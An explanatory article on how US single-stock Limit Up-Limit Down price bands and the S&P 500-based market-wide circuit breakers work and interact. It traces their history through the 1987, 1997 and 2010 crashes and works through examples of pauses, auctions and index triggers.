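# How single-stock price bands and market-wide circuit breakers fit together

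## Why do stock markets have two levels of trading halt?

A trading halt is a period in which an exchange accepts orders but completes no trades. Exchanges in the United States and many other countries halt trading at two levels. At the lower level, they halt one stock whose price has moved too far too fast. At the upper level, they halt every stock when the market as a whole has fallen by a set percentage. The US rule for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), sets a price band around each stock's recent price and prohibits trades outside it. The US rule for the whole market, the market-wide circuit breaker, is based on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large companies. Regulators and exchanges introduced the two levels at different times, after different crashes.

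### How a market runs out of buyers

Most share trading runs through an order book, which is an exchange's list of the prices at which people will trade. A bid is an order to buy at up to a stated price, and an offer is an order to sell at no less than a stated price. If the best bid for a share is $49.99 and the best offer is $50.01, no shares trade until someone accepts the other side's price. A market order names no price, so it trades immediately at the best prices available. A market order to sell 100 shares will probably fetch $49.99. A market order to sell 100,000 shares uses up the bids at $49.99, then the bids at $49.98, and so on down the list.

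How far the price drops depends on how many bids are waiting, which is roughly what traders mean by liquidity. Many of the bids come from market makers, firms that post a bid and an offer at the same time and earn the difference. Computer programs now do most of this work and can withdraw a bid in a fraction of a second. Withdrawing is a sensible precaution for a firm that doesn't know why prices are moving sharply, but when many firms do it together, almost no bids are left for the sell orders that keep arriving. Stop-loss orders then add to the selling. An investor might leave an instruction to sell if the price drops to $45. At that price the instruction becomes a market order, which pushes the price towards another investor's stop at $44. The loss of bids and the stop-loss selling can all happen within a few minutes.

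A halt breaks the sequence by letting orders accumulate. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange operator IEX, explains that traders can add and cancel orders during a halt but the exchange matches none of them, so the book can become "crossed", with bids above offers. At the end of a halt in March 2020, for example, the best bid for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, was $205 and the best offer was $187. About 25,000 shares on each side could trade at around $193. The exchange that lists the security, known as the primary listing exchange, then runs a reopening auction that matches the collected orders at a single price, and ordinary trading resumes from there. The hope is that a price based on thousands of orders will be more reliable than one set by whichever bid happened to be left.

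### The fuse and the main switch

In electrical engineering, selectivity means that the safeguard nearest a fault acts before the wider one. In a house, for example, each room's circuit has its own fuse and the whole house has a main switch. If a faulty kettle shorts the kitchen circuit, the kitchen fuse should blow and the bedroom lamps should stay on. The main switch should trip only if the fault spreads beyond the kitchen.

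Having two levels of trading halt seems to make sense for stock markets. A botched order in one company's stock is no reason to shut the whole market, and hundreds of separate halts are a clumsy response to a general panic. But the two levels can affect each other. A market-wide breaker is triggered by a fall in an index, which is calculated from the last prices of its member stocks, including any that are already halted. Investors also trade the whole market as a single item, through funds and futures, so trouble can start there and spread to single stocks. The two kinds of halt may therefore act in the wrong order, or one may hide, delay or trigger the other. Hardly anybody in the US had reason to consider this for 22 years, because the country had introduced market-wide breakers first and had no common rule for halting single stocks.

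### 1987: halts that nobody had planned

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The Brady Report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced the start of the decline to bad trade figures and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. It blamed mechanical selling for turning the decline into a crash. Portfolio insurers, firms that undertook to limit big investors' losses by selling as prices fell, sold regardless of price. They sold both shares and index futures, contracts whose value moves with a stock index, so that a trader can buy or sell the whole market at once. Arbitrageurs, who buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, spread the selling from futures to shares. That Monday, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the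 equivalent of $2.8 billion in futures. Other institutions expected more of this selling and sold ahead of it.

Only about 3% of publicly traded US shares changed hands over the four trading days to 19 October, yet the US stock market as a whole lost about $1 trillion in value. The task force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". There were enough bids for any one large seller, but far too few for all of them to sell at once.

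The Tuesday matters more for the history of halts. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a study by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission that also looks back at 1987, reports that by midday on 20 October trading had stopped in numerous single stocks because sell orders swamped buy orders. Several options and futures exchanges had also suspended trading, each on its own decision. Rumours spread that some clearinghouses, which guarantee trades until they settle, had failed. There were therefore many halts at both levels in 1987, but nobody had planned or coordinated them.

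The task force concluded that shares, share options and index futures were economically one market, and it recommended trading halts that would apply to all of them together. The Brady Report, as quoted by the SEC staff, called the alternative "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The first market-wide rule took effect in October 1988. It required all trading to stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (12% at the time) from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points (19%). The regulators wanted an orderly halt in place of an improvised one, and time for possible buyers to learn of the fall and respond to it. They said they were not trying to keep prices from reaching new levels.

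### 1997: the main switch trips too soon

A threshold fixed in points becomes a smaller percentage of the index as the index rises. By July 1996, a 250-point fall in the Dow was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the two triggers to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but the Dow kept rising, and the new triggers soon shrank as percentages too.

On 27 October 1997, fear of turmoil in Asian economies drove US shares lower. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. This was the first use of the rule in its nine years. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a second halt. Because so little of the day remained, that halt closed the market half an hour early.

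The SEC staff interviewed the most active firms and found almost none that had needed the break. The market-wide halts had come during heavy but ordinary selling, as the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. Dealers described trading before the first halt as orderly, no firm reported panic selling or a shortage of cash, and most trading desks waited for the half hour to pass. The second halt may have done some harm, since the prospect of an early close seems to have hurried sellers during the last 24 minutes (traders call this pull towards a threshold the magnet effect). The next morning the Dow dropped another 188 points, but it finished the day up 4.71%. In testimony the following year, the SEC said that the markets had been working efficiently when the halts came, with no breakdown threatening.

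The exchanges responded by making the market-wide circuit breaker much harder to trip. From April 1998 the triggers were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. The new rules also favoured a normal end to the day, because the early close had caused the most discontent. Under a clause that attracted little notice for twelve years, a 10% fall at or after 2:30 p.m. would not halt trading.

### 6 May 2010: the gap between the levels

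Shares were already down on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with investors anxious about Greek government debt. At about 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, the most heavily traded future on the S&P 500, as a hedge for shares it held. The investor used a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sent orders at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and after some minutes began to dump them, partly on each other. Those trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster as the firms traded faster among themselves.

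Almost no buyers were left by then. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the worst 15 seconds, which ended at 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices fell another 1.7% in that time. Standing orders to buy the futures had dropped from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a paper on high-frequency trading, those orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning.

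At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's own system paused the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard, Stop Logic, acts when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and carry the price outside a fixed range. Its designers originally had thin night-time markets in mind. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the contract reopened with a bid of 1056.50 and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The timing is consistent with the pause having turned the market, but a single episode cannot prove it, and CME had reasons to favor that explanation. The pause is also hard to place in the two-level scheme, because it stopped only one instrument, but one that represented the whole market.

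Arbitrage had meanwhile spread the selling to shares, much as in 1987. The Dow reached its low between 2:45 and 2:47, about 9% below the previous close, without triggering the market-wide breaker. The steep part of the fall began at about 2:40. Under the 1998 rules, the 10% halt had lapsed for the day at 2:30, so only a 20% fall could have stopped trading. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and industry advisers, gives the usual explanation, which is true but incomplete, that the 9% fall was short of the 10% threshold.

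Some stocks fell much further than the market as a whole. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the futures and securities regulators, compared each security's low with its price at 2:40. About 86% of securities had lows within 10% of that price. The other 14% fell further, and some traded at one cent. Well-known stocks also diverged, with Procter & Gamble dropping 36% and Coca-Cola 3.5%. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15, more than a minute and a half after the E-mini had reopened, so the recovery in futures had not yet stopped its fall.

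Regulators counted about 3.55 million shares that traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at 90% or more below their 2:40 prices, for a total of $557,516, or roughly 16 cents a share. Nobody thought the companies were worth so little. Market makers who were required to show both a bid and an offer could use a stub quote, a bid at a cent or so that they never expected to fill. Once the genuine bids had gone, market orders to sell could trade only against these stubs. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), listed funds that hold baskets of shares or bonds, fared worst, making up about 70% of the securities that fell 60% or more and had trades cancelled afterwards.

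The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed its own trading in a stock after a sharp move. But the same stock also traded on many venues that did not slow down, so orders could go to places with even fewer bids. Some people told the CFTC and SEC staff that the mechanism had therefore deepened the falls. Others thought it had drawn in buyers, and the staff did not settle the question. Whichever side was right, the design was weak because slowing trading on one exchange could not stop it on the others.

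### Two repairs

In 2010 the exchanges adopted the lower level of halt, circuit breakers for single stocks, under a common rule. CFTC and SEC staff had explained that May that pausing trading in an affected stock would give buyers, human and automated, time to send in orders for it. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) later replaced these breakers. It keeps the pause and also prohibits trades outside a price band. A one-cent bid can still sit in the order book, but no seller can trade with it because it is far outside the band. The SEC also banned market makers from posting stub quotes, which are quotes priced far from the market.

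The market-wide rules changed next, in 2012. The triggers were lowered to 7%, 13% and 20%, and the S&P 500 replaced the Dow because it covers more of the market and the main futures and funds track it. The first two halts became shorter and can now be triggered until 3:25 p.m. The changes since 1988 are listed below.

| Year | Index | Triggers | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
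| 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (by then 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day, by trigger and time |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

The 7% trigger was a compromise, not a figure derived from a theory of markets. The industry concluded after the 1997 halts that its triggers were too low, but came to think they were too high after the 2010 flash crash. The MWCB Working Group says that in 2012 the industry in effect decided to "split the difference".

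Under the newer rules, the fall on 6 May 2010 would almost certainly have triggered the market-wide circuit breaker. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded 8.5% below its previous close that afternoon, well past the 7% threshold, and the time of day would no longer have mattered. A halt would have prevented many of the one-cent trades, but it would also have stopped trading in the 86% of securities that had kept roughly in step with the market. The single-stock bands might not have been very selective either. LULD's bands for most large stocks lie 5% from a recent average price, and the main indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes, so many ordinary stocks could have hit their bands just as the market-wide breaker was about to trigger.

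## How does each US level decide when to halt?

Both US levels rely on calculations from live prices. LULD requires a separate calculation for each of more than 10,000 stocks and funds, while the market-wide circuit breaker requires only one, for the S&P 500. Two securities information processors (SIPs), central services that combine the quotes and trades of all US exchanges, do most of the arithmetic. One handles the stocks that Nasdaq lists and the other handles the rest, under the same rules. The exchanges jointly wrote the LULD plan, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reprints its text.

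### A band that follows the stock

The SIP starts from a reference price, the average price of the stock's trades over the past five minutes. Each trade counts equally, whether it is for 100 shares or 10,000. Odd lots, which are too small to set the official last price, don't count. If the stock hasn't traded for five minutes, the previous reference price stays in effect.

The SIP updates this average continuously but changes the reference price only when the average differs from it by at least 1%. Each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. If the reference price is $25, for example, the average has to fall to $24.75 or rise to $25.25 before the band moves.

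The day's first reference price is normally the opening price on the primary listing exchange. If that exchange hasn't opened the stock by 9:35 a.m., the SIP instead uses the average price of trades that other exchanges reported in the previous five minutes. A stock that opens late can trade elsewhere for up to five minutes without a price band.

The bands lie a fixed percentage, *p*, on either side of the reference price, and the SIP rounds them to the nearest cent:

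lower band = reference price × (1 − *p*)

upper band = reference price × (1 + *p*)

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 consists of stocks in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, plus exchange-traded products (ETPs) that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
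|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

Leveraged ETPs, which aim to multiply the daily return of an index, are always in Tier 2, and their price bands widen with the multiple. A fund that aims for three times an index's daily return has a 30% band if it closed above $3.

In the last 25 minutes before the close, the SIP doubles the percentage band for all Tier 1 securities and for Tier 2 securities at $3 or less, so most large stocks have a 10% band. Cboe's *Limit Up/Limit Down FAQ* (2020) explains that the SIP also used to double the bands for every stock in the first 15 minutes of the day. The exchanges ended that on 24 February 2020, two weeks before the first market-wide halt of that year.

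### From the band to a pause

The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the plan, uses the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25.00 and bands at $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose a large seller takes every bid from $25.00 down to $23.75 at 11:00 a.m. All of these trades are legal, including those at exactly $23.75. The best remaining bid is $23.50, which is outside the band, so the SIP marks it non-executable.

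Other sellers would accept $23.60, but exchanges may not display an offer below the lower band of $23.75. By default, Cboe raises the price of such an order to $23.75, but the seller can choose to have it cancelled instead. A market order to sell trades only with bids inside the band, and Cboe generally cancels the rest. Sell orders therefore accumulate at $23.75, where nobody is buying.

The stock is now in a Limit State because the best offer across all exchanges equals the lower band. A best bid equal to the upper band, $26.25, would have the same effect. The offer must be for at least one round lot, usually 100 shares. The SIP labels the offer and stops updating the bands, and a 15-second count begins.

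The stock leaves the Limit State if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at $23.75 or the sellers cancel them. The SIP then immediately calculates a new average that includes any trades from the Limit State. If the average is $24.60, the new bands are $23.37 and $25.83, so the stock can fall a little further.

If some shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the primary listing exchange must declare a Trading Pause, and every other trading venue must stop as well. A band without a pause would block a mistaken trade, but it could also trap a stock whose value really had changed, because the average can't move if nobody trades. The pause and the auction after it let the stock reach a price outside the band.

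In this example, the pause begins at 11:00:15. At 11:05:15 the primary listing exchange tries to hold a reopening auction, unless it has meanwhile declared a regulatory halt, the type it uses when the whole market stops. The price bands don't apply to the auction, which has its own limit, called a collar. According to Cboe, the collar starts 5% beyond the band the stock hit. Five percent of $23.75 is $1.19, so the lowest permitted auction price is $22.56.

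If the orders match at $23.00, the stock reopens there. That becomes the new reference price, with bands at $21.85 and $24.15. If the orders would match only at $22.00, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the limit by another $1.19, to $21.37. It can keep extending the pause and widening the collar, so the pause lasts at least five minutes.

Other exchanges can't resume trading until the SIP has sent new bands, which normally means waiting for the primary listing exchange to reopen the stock. But if the primary listing exchange can't reopen it because its systems have failed, the SIP publishes bands centred on the price at which the stock was stuck, and trading can resume elsewhere. Trading can't resume this way until ten minutes after the pause began, and the bands are three times their usual width for the first 30 seconds. A stock that is still paused in the last ten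 minutes of the trading day has no reopening auction and goes straight to the closing auction.

The primary listing exchange can also pause a stock in a straddle state, in which the best bid or offer is outside the bands but there is no Limit State. The example stock would be in one if its best bid were $23.50 and its best offer $24.50. The exchange doesn't have to act, and it usually has no reason to. The LULD Operating Committee counted 1,038,459 straddle states in 2025 and regards them as much less important than Limit States, since they reflect only a wide gap between the bid and offer. By its count, a third occurred in the first 15 minutes. That is a far higher rate per minute than later in the day, but it doesn't support the committee's statement that straddle states occur overwhelmingly at the opening.

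### How often stocks pause

The LULD Operating Committee reported 10,763 Trading Pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. That is an average of 43 per trading day, but the busiest tenth of days had about 75 or more. Limit States rose from 75,217 to 97,195 over the same period, and only 11.1% of them led to a pause in 2025, against 11.7% in 2024. The stock carries on trading without a pause in almost nine cases out of ten, so the 15-second wait matters a good deal.

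About 17% of the pauses in 2025 came in the first 15 minutes, which make up less than 4% of the trading day.

Most pauses occur in smaller companies' stocks. The committee reports that about 65% occur in Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of all securities, though its daily averages suggest a share of about 70%. Relative to their number, the cheapest stocks pause most often. In 2025, about 268 stocks were priced under $0.75 and together had seven pauses a day, so each paused about once every 38 trading days. A Tier 2 stock at $3 or more paused about once every 145 trading days.

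Trading in a large company's stock pauses roughly once in ten years. The 1,012 Tier 1 stocks had about 21 Limit States a day in 2025, but only about 2% of these led to a pause, compared with 12% for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or more. This is probably because more traders are ready to buy a well-known stock within 15 seconds. ETPs made up 38% of all securities but had only about 4% of the pauses, a much better record than on 6 May 2010.

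The committee concluded that the bands need no adjustment, but its evidence is mostly counts, which can't show whether the paused stocks reopened at more reliable prices.

### One index for the whole market

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading six times from 1988 to early 2022, twice in October 1997 and four times in March 2020. LULD produces more pauses than that on an average day. The market-wide circuit breaker's 2012 triggers were a pilot for almost ten years, until the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made them permanent.

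The calculation is simpler than LULD's. According to the MWCB Working Group, the SIP calculates the day's three trigger values at 7:00 a.m., and again at 8:00, from the S&P 500's value at 4:00 p.m. on the previous trading day. If the index closed at 6,000, Level 1 (a 7% fall) is at 5,580, Level 2 (13%) at 5,220 and Level 3 (20%) at 4,800. These values stay fixed all day. From 9:30 a.m. the SIP receives a new index value every second and compares it with them. Market-wide circuit breakers have no equivalent of LULD's 15-second Limit State, so the market has no chance to recover between reaching a trigger value and the halt.

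Since the 15-minute halts at Levels 1 and 2 can't begin at or after 3:25 p.m., the latest one ends just before 3:40, which leaves 20 minutes for ordinary trading. Each of these two levels can halt trading only once a day. If the index recovered to 5% down after a Level 1 halt and then dropped past 7% again, trading would continue unless the fall reached 13%. Level 3 can halt trading at any time of the day and closes the market until the next morning. All three levels apply only to falls in the index.

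Connault points out that the index uses a member stock's closing price from the previous day until that stock has an eligible trade. In the first minutes after 9:30, the SIP may therefore be comparing the index's previous close with a value that still includes some of the previous day's prices.

### How the halt message travels

S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the S&P 500 and sends its values to the SIP through Cboe. The MWCB Working Group describes three copies of this feed, two from separate data centres and one for emergencies, and the SIP can switch between them. When the index is down 7%, the SIP that handles stocks not listed on Nasdaq sends a "Breach Level 1" message to its own subscribers and to the other SIP, which passes it on. Each primary listing exchange then sends back a separate halt message for every stock it lists. In March 2020, the exchanges sent these messages for more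 than 9,000 stocks and funds, and the SIPs forwarded them to brokers and the other exchanges.

Connault calls this exchange of messages "a bit wasteful", since every venue could stop at the first message. In the halt of 9 March 2020, he found that NYSE Arca matched a trade of 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, eBay's primary listing exchange, had halted the stock. He considers such delays largely harmless. In the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (September 2020), Cboe, IEX, Nasdaq and the NYSE exchanges all report that they stop trading in every stock when they receive the breach message.

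US options exchanges must halt when the stock market does, and in March 2020 they stopped trading in about 900,000 different contracts. About 5,000 options trades still reached the options data service after the four halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. The Brady task force had wanted shares and futures to halt together, but 32 years later CME, where the E-mini trades, still didn't subscribe to the SIPs' stock data. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had set up, and then stopped trading manually about a minute later. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the meantime, and those trades were not cancelled.

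After the 15-minute market-wide halt, the primary listing exchanges send a "Resume" message for each stock and hold their reopening auctions. The halt is the same length everywhere, but each exchange reopens under its own rules, and the SEC notes that the market-wide rules set no deadline for trading to resume. Other exchanges' rules require them to wait until the primary listing exchange has reopened the stock and the SIP has sent a new LULD band for it, so the single-stock level has to be working again before a market-wide halt can fully end. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its S&P 500 futures five minutes before the stock market so that stock traders have a current price to go by.

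A Level 3 closure needs a different restart, which the exchanges have never had to carry out. When they prepared to test it in 2019, they found that they had different plans for opening the next day. They have since agreed to open as they would on any other morning. The listing exchanges send the resume messages between 3:35 and 4:00 a.m., under the procedures in the CTA Plan overview.

Market-wide halts are rare, so the exchanges depend on tests. The SEC's 2022 order requires the New York Stock Exchange to take part in every industry-wide test, and to join the other exchanges in sending the SEC an analysis within six months of any real halt. Some trading firms must also take part in tests. MIAX's *2026 Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing on Saturday, April 11, 2026* (2026) announced one such test for a day when the markets were closed.

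### Speed against distance

| | LULD | Market-wide circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price | Average trade price over the past five minutes | S&P 500 at the previous close |
| Direction | Rises and falls | Falls only |
| Delay before a halt | 15 seconds in a Limit State | None, apart from the one-second index updates and the time messages take |
| Duration | At least five minutes | 15 minutes at Levels 1 and 2; rest of the day at Level 3 |
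| Hours | 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. at Levels 1 and 2; until 4:00 p.m. at Level 3 |
| Repeats | No limit | Once a day for each level |
| Who declares the halt | Primary listing exchange | Primary listing exchanges, after the SIP reports the breach |

The LULD hours are for the bands described here. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds a simpler set of bands for overnight trading, expected to start on 6 December 2026.

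The choice of reference price matters most. LULD in effect measures how fast a price is moving, while the market-wide breaker measures how far the index has fallen since the previous close. Suppose a Tier 1 stock falls steadily from $100 by $1 a minute, with evenly spaced trades. Its five-minute average is about $2.50 above the current price. Under the 1% rule, the reference price can be almost $1 above that average, so the stock is at most about $3.50 below the reference price. The lower band is nearly $5 below the reference price, so the stock stays above the band and can lose 10% in ten minutes without a pause. If the S&P 500 fell from its previous close at the same rate, the whole market would halt after seven minutes.

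A sudden fall can have the opposite result. If the S&P 500 is up 4% by noon and then drops 8% within a minute, it is only about 4.3% below the previous close, so the market-wide breaker doesn't trigger. But many of its member stocks would probably have reached their lower bands.

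## How are the two US levels meant to fit together, and what do the rules leave open?

The SEC approved both LULD and the new market-wide rules on 31 May 2012. It had asked whether pauses in many stocks could delay a market-wide halt, and whether enough pauses should trigger one. The rules contain no such trigger. A market-wide halt depends only on the S&P 500, while a Trading Pause in a stock depends only on that stock's price.

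Regulators meant the two levels to handle different kinds of trouble. According to the SEC, the exchanges proposed single-stock pauses because the sudden fall of 6 May 2010 hit many securities but wasn't broad enough to trigger the market-wide breaker. A general fall that stops many stocks one at a time is harder to handle, because the market-wide halt depends on an index calculated from those stocks' prices.

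### Two approvals on one day

The exchanges filed the LULD plan in April 2011 and the new market-wide rules that September. After the flash crash, an advisory committee to the CFTC and SEC had recommended reviewing the market-wide breaker. The exchanges explained in the Federal Register (2011) that they took up the committee's recommendations with some changes, and that they wanted a better measure of when to halt all stocks after a rapid decline.

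According to the MWCB Working Group, the committee preferred an index that moves closely with the main futures and funds, so that the breaker would measure volatility across markets. The regulators' joint report on the crash added that using the S&P 500 would make it easier to coordinate halts with the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund. The Brady task force had asked for much the same in 1988. Coordinating shares with futures doesn't settle how a halt in one stock should relate to a halt in all of them.

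The SEC raised that problem when it invited comments on the market-wide rules. In the SEC's announcement, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, asked for views on how the changes "might work together" with LULD. The SEC also asked whether pauses in many S&P 500 stocks could make the index hard to calculate, whether the index could become stale in a general fall and delay the market-wide halt, and whether the market-wide breaker should trigger if enough single stocks had stopped trading.

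The SEC received seven letters and summarised them in an order of 28 December 2011, printed in the Federal Register (2012). SIFMA, a trade association for banks and brokers, wanted a market-wide halt to follow once enough single stocks were halted, because the S&P 500 might be inaccurate when many of its members weren't trading. CME Group and Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also worried about the index in a broad sell-off. The SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve or reject the rules, and said it should consider the two proposals together "to help assure these mechanisms interact appropriately with one another".

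CME objected more fundamentally to LULD itself. *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis, the National Market* (2012), the SEC's LULD approval order in the Federal Register, reports CME's complaint that the plan took no account of the market-wide breakers. CME argued that pausing single stocks without halting the market would impair the calculation of indexes and so affect every market that relies on them. It also thought that when buyers were scarce across the market, a complicated and poorly coordinated set of halts would drive more of them away. It preferred market-wide breakers combined with automated checks such as price bands, limits on order size and its own Stop Logic. CME had an interest in the outcome, since traders in its index futures rely on live share prices, but its point about index calculation is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't depend on that interest.

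Other letters described different ways halts could interfere with each other. The Security Traders Association of New York warned that several mechanisms triggering at once could confuse traders unless the rules specified how to handle this. At the time, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq still had their own safeguards in addition to the common ones. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, was concerned that if some of the stocks in an ETF were paused, traders would be less sure what the fund was worth and would quote wider spreads, which might push the fund itself into a Limit State. Arbitrageurs who couldn't hedge might also stay away.

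The exchanges replied that LULD would benefit investors and shouldn't wait for further work on coordination with the options and futures markets. They promised to revisit coordination during the pilot. The SEC accepted this and wrote that some of the issues were difficult to evaluate without practical experience.

The evidence at the time came partly from simulations. SEC staff applied the proposed rules to three months of past trading and found only one pause in a large index stock. New York Stock Exchange staff simulated trading on 6 May 2010 with price bands in place, and the worst five-minute fall in Accenture's shares shrank from 99.98% to 6.43%. They didn't have time to include Limit States and Trading Pauses, so their simulation couldn't show how many stocks would have stopped trading that afternoon or how the halts would have affected the index.

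The two sets of rules were legally tied at first. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed* (2021) says the market-wide pilot was to last as long as the LULD pilot. The exchange ended that link in April 2019, when LULD became permanent but the market-wide rules did not.

### A slow fall and a fast one

Simple arithmetic shows which level acts first. Suppose the S&P 500 starts at its previous close, all its members then fall by the same percentage, and trades come at even intervals. Every S&P 500 stock is in Tier 1, so nearly all have bands 5% above and below their reference prices.

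If the stocks fall 7% over an hour, they lose about 0.12% a minute. The five-minute average is then about 0.3% above the current price, and under the 1% rule the reference price can be almost another 1% higher. Each stock therefore stays within about 1.3% of its reference price, well short of the 5% drop needed to reach the band. After an hour the index is down 7% and Level 1 halts the market, although no stock has paused. The lack of pauses is reasonable, since no stock has moved unusually fast at any moment.

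If the stocks all fall at a rate of 7% in two minutes, they reach their lower bands, 5% down, after 86 seconds. The average has dropped only about 0.7% by then, too little to change the reference price. No stock can trade any lower, so the index stops two percentage points short of Level 1. If nobody buys the shares on offer at the bands, every stock in the index pauses 15 seconds later. Trading in large companies has then stopped without a market-wide halt. A market-wide halt would also stop CME's index futures, but without one the E-mini could continue to trade while the shares behind it did not.

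The stocks can reopen five minutes after that, nearly seven minutes after the fall began. The first auction collar allows prices as low as 9.75% below the starting point. Suppose the stocks all reopen 9% down, one after another. The index falls a little with each auction and reaches Level 1 when stocks making up half its weight have reopened. The market-wide halt then stops those stocks again for 15 minutes, and it begins before the other half have reopened.

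Buyers usually prevent pauses in large companies' stocks and might do so here, but most Limit States occur on days when other stocks are trading normally. If buyers promptly take all the shares offered at each band, the SIP recalculates the average and lowers the band slightly each time. The index then reaches a 7% fall after about two and a half minutes, roughly half a minute later than without bands. Without buyers, the delay is at least five minutes.

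A fall of 7% in a little under four and a half minutes separates the slow case from the fast one. A slower fall reaches Level 1 before the bands, while a faster one reaches the bands first and leaves the index stuck somewhere between 5% and 7% down. Real sell-offs would shift this dividing line, because trades usually come faster as prices drop. Each trade counts equally in the average, so a burst of trades at low prices pulls the reference price down sooner and gives the stock more room to fall.

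Which threshold is reached first also depends on how far the index is already down when the sudden fall begins. If it is down about 2.1%, another 5% takes it to Level 1, and the single-stock bands and the market-wide breaker reach their thresholds together. If it is down more, the market-wide breaker acts first. The bands can therefore obstruct Level 1 only when the market was flat, up or down by less than about 2.1% before the fall, which is also when a sudden crash is most likely to be a surprise.

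GETCO, an electronic trading firm, suggested measuring each band from the stock's previous close, as futures exchanges do, which would have given both levels the same starting point. But with 5% bands, even in a slow fall, stocks would have hit their bands before the index had fallen 7%, so the single-stock level would have obstructed Level 1 in every general decline. The exchanges preferred a reference price that moves with the stock, which limits the problem to fast falls.

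### When part of the index stands still

In a crash, some stocks in an index are paused and some haven't opened, while the rest continue to trade. S&P Dow Jones Indices keeps using the last price of a stopped stock, which becomes stale as the rest of the market moves.

Let *w* be the share of the index, by weight, that has stopped, and let *d* be the percentage fall at which those stocks' prices are stuck. For the index to be down 7%, the rest must have fallen by

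fall needed in the rest = (7 − *w* × *d*) / (1 − *w*)

Suppose that stocks with 40% of the index's weight haven't opened, so the index still uses their previous closing prices. Then *w* is 0.4 and *d* is 0, and the other stocks must fall 11.7% to trigger Level 1. If stocks with 30% of the weight are paused at 5% down, the other stocks must fall 7.9%. The table gives more cases.

| Share of the index stopped | Its last prices are down | Fall needed in the rest for Level 1 |
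|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 0% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 5% | 7.9% |
| 60% | 5% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 6.3% |

Unopened stocks distort the index much more than paused ones, because a stock paused at its lower band has already contributed most of a 7% fall, while an unopened stock has contributed nothing. Pauses matter most when they are very common, but then the remaining stocks are probably close to their own bands and can't fall 10% or 15% quickly.

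Stale prices can bring a market-wide halt forward as well as delay it, as the last row of the table shows. If a fifth of the index is stuck at 10% down, the other stocks need to fall only 6.3% to trigger the halt. Buyers may be willing to pay more for the stopped stocks by then, but the index can't include their bids until the stocks trade.

A delayed Level 1 halt also leaves less room before Level 2. The two triggers are normally six percentage points apart. In the example with 40% of the index unopened, Level 1 halts the market when the other stocks are down 11.7%. If every stock then opens or reopens at that level, the index will be down 11.7% too, only 1.3 points short of Level 2. If more than about 46% of the index were unopened, the index would be down more than 13% when trading resumed on the same assumption, and a second 15-minute halt would follow almost immediately. The calculation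 assumes that the halt fails in its main purpose of attracting buyers, so it describes a bad outcome, not a likely one.

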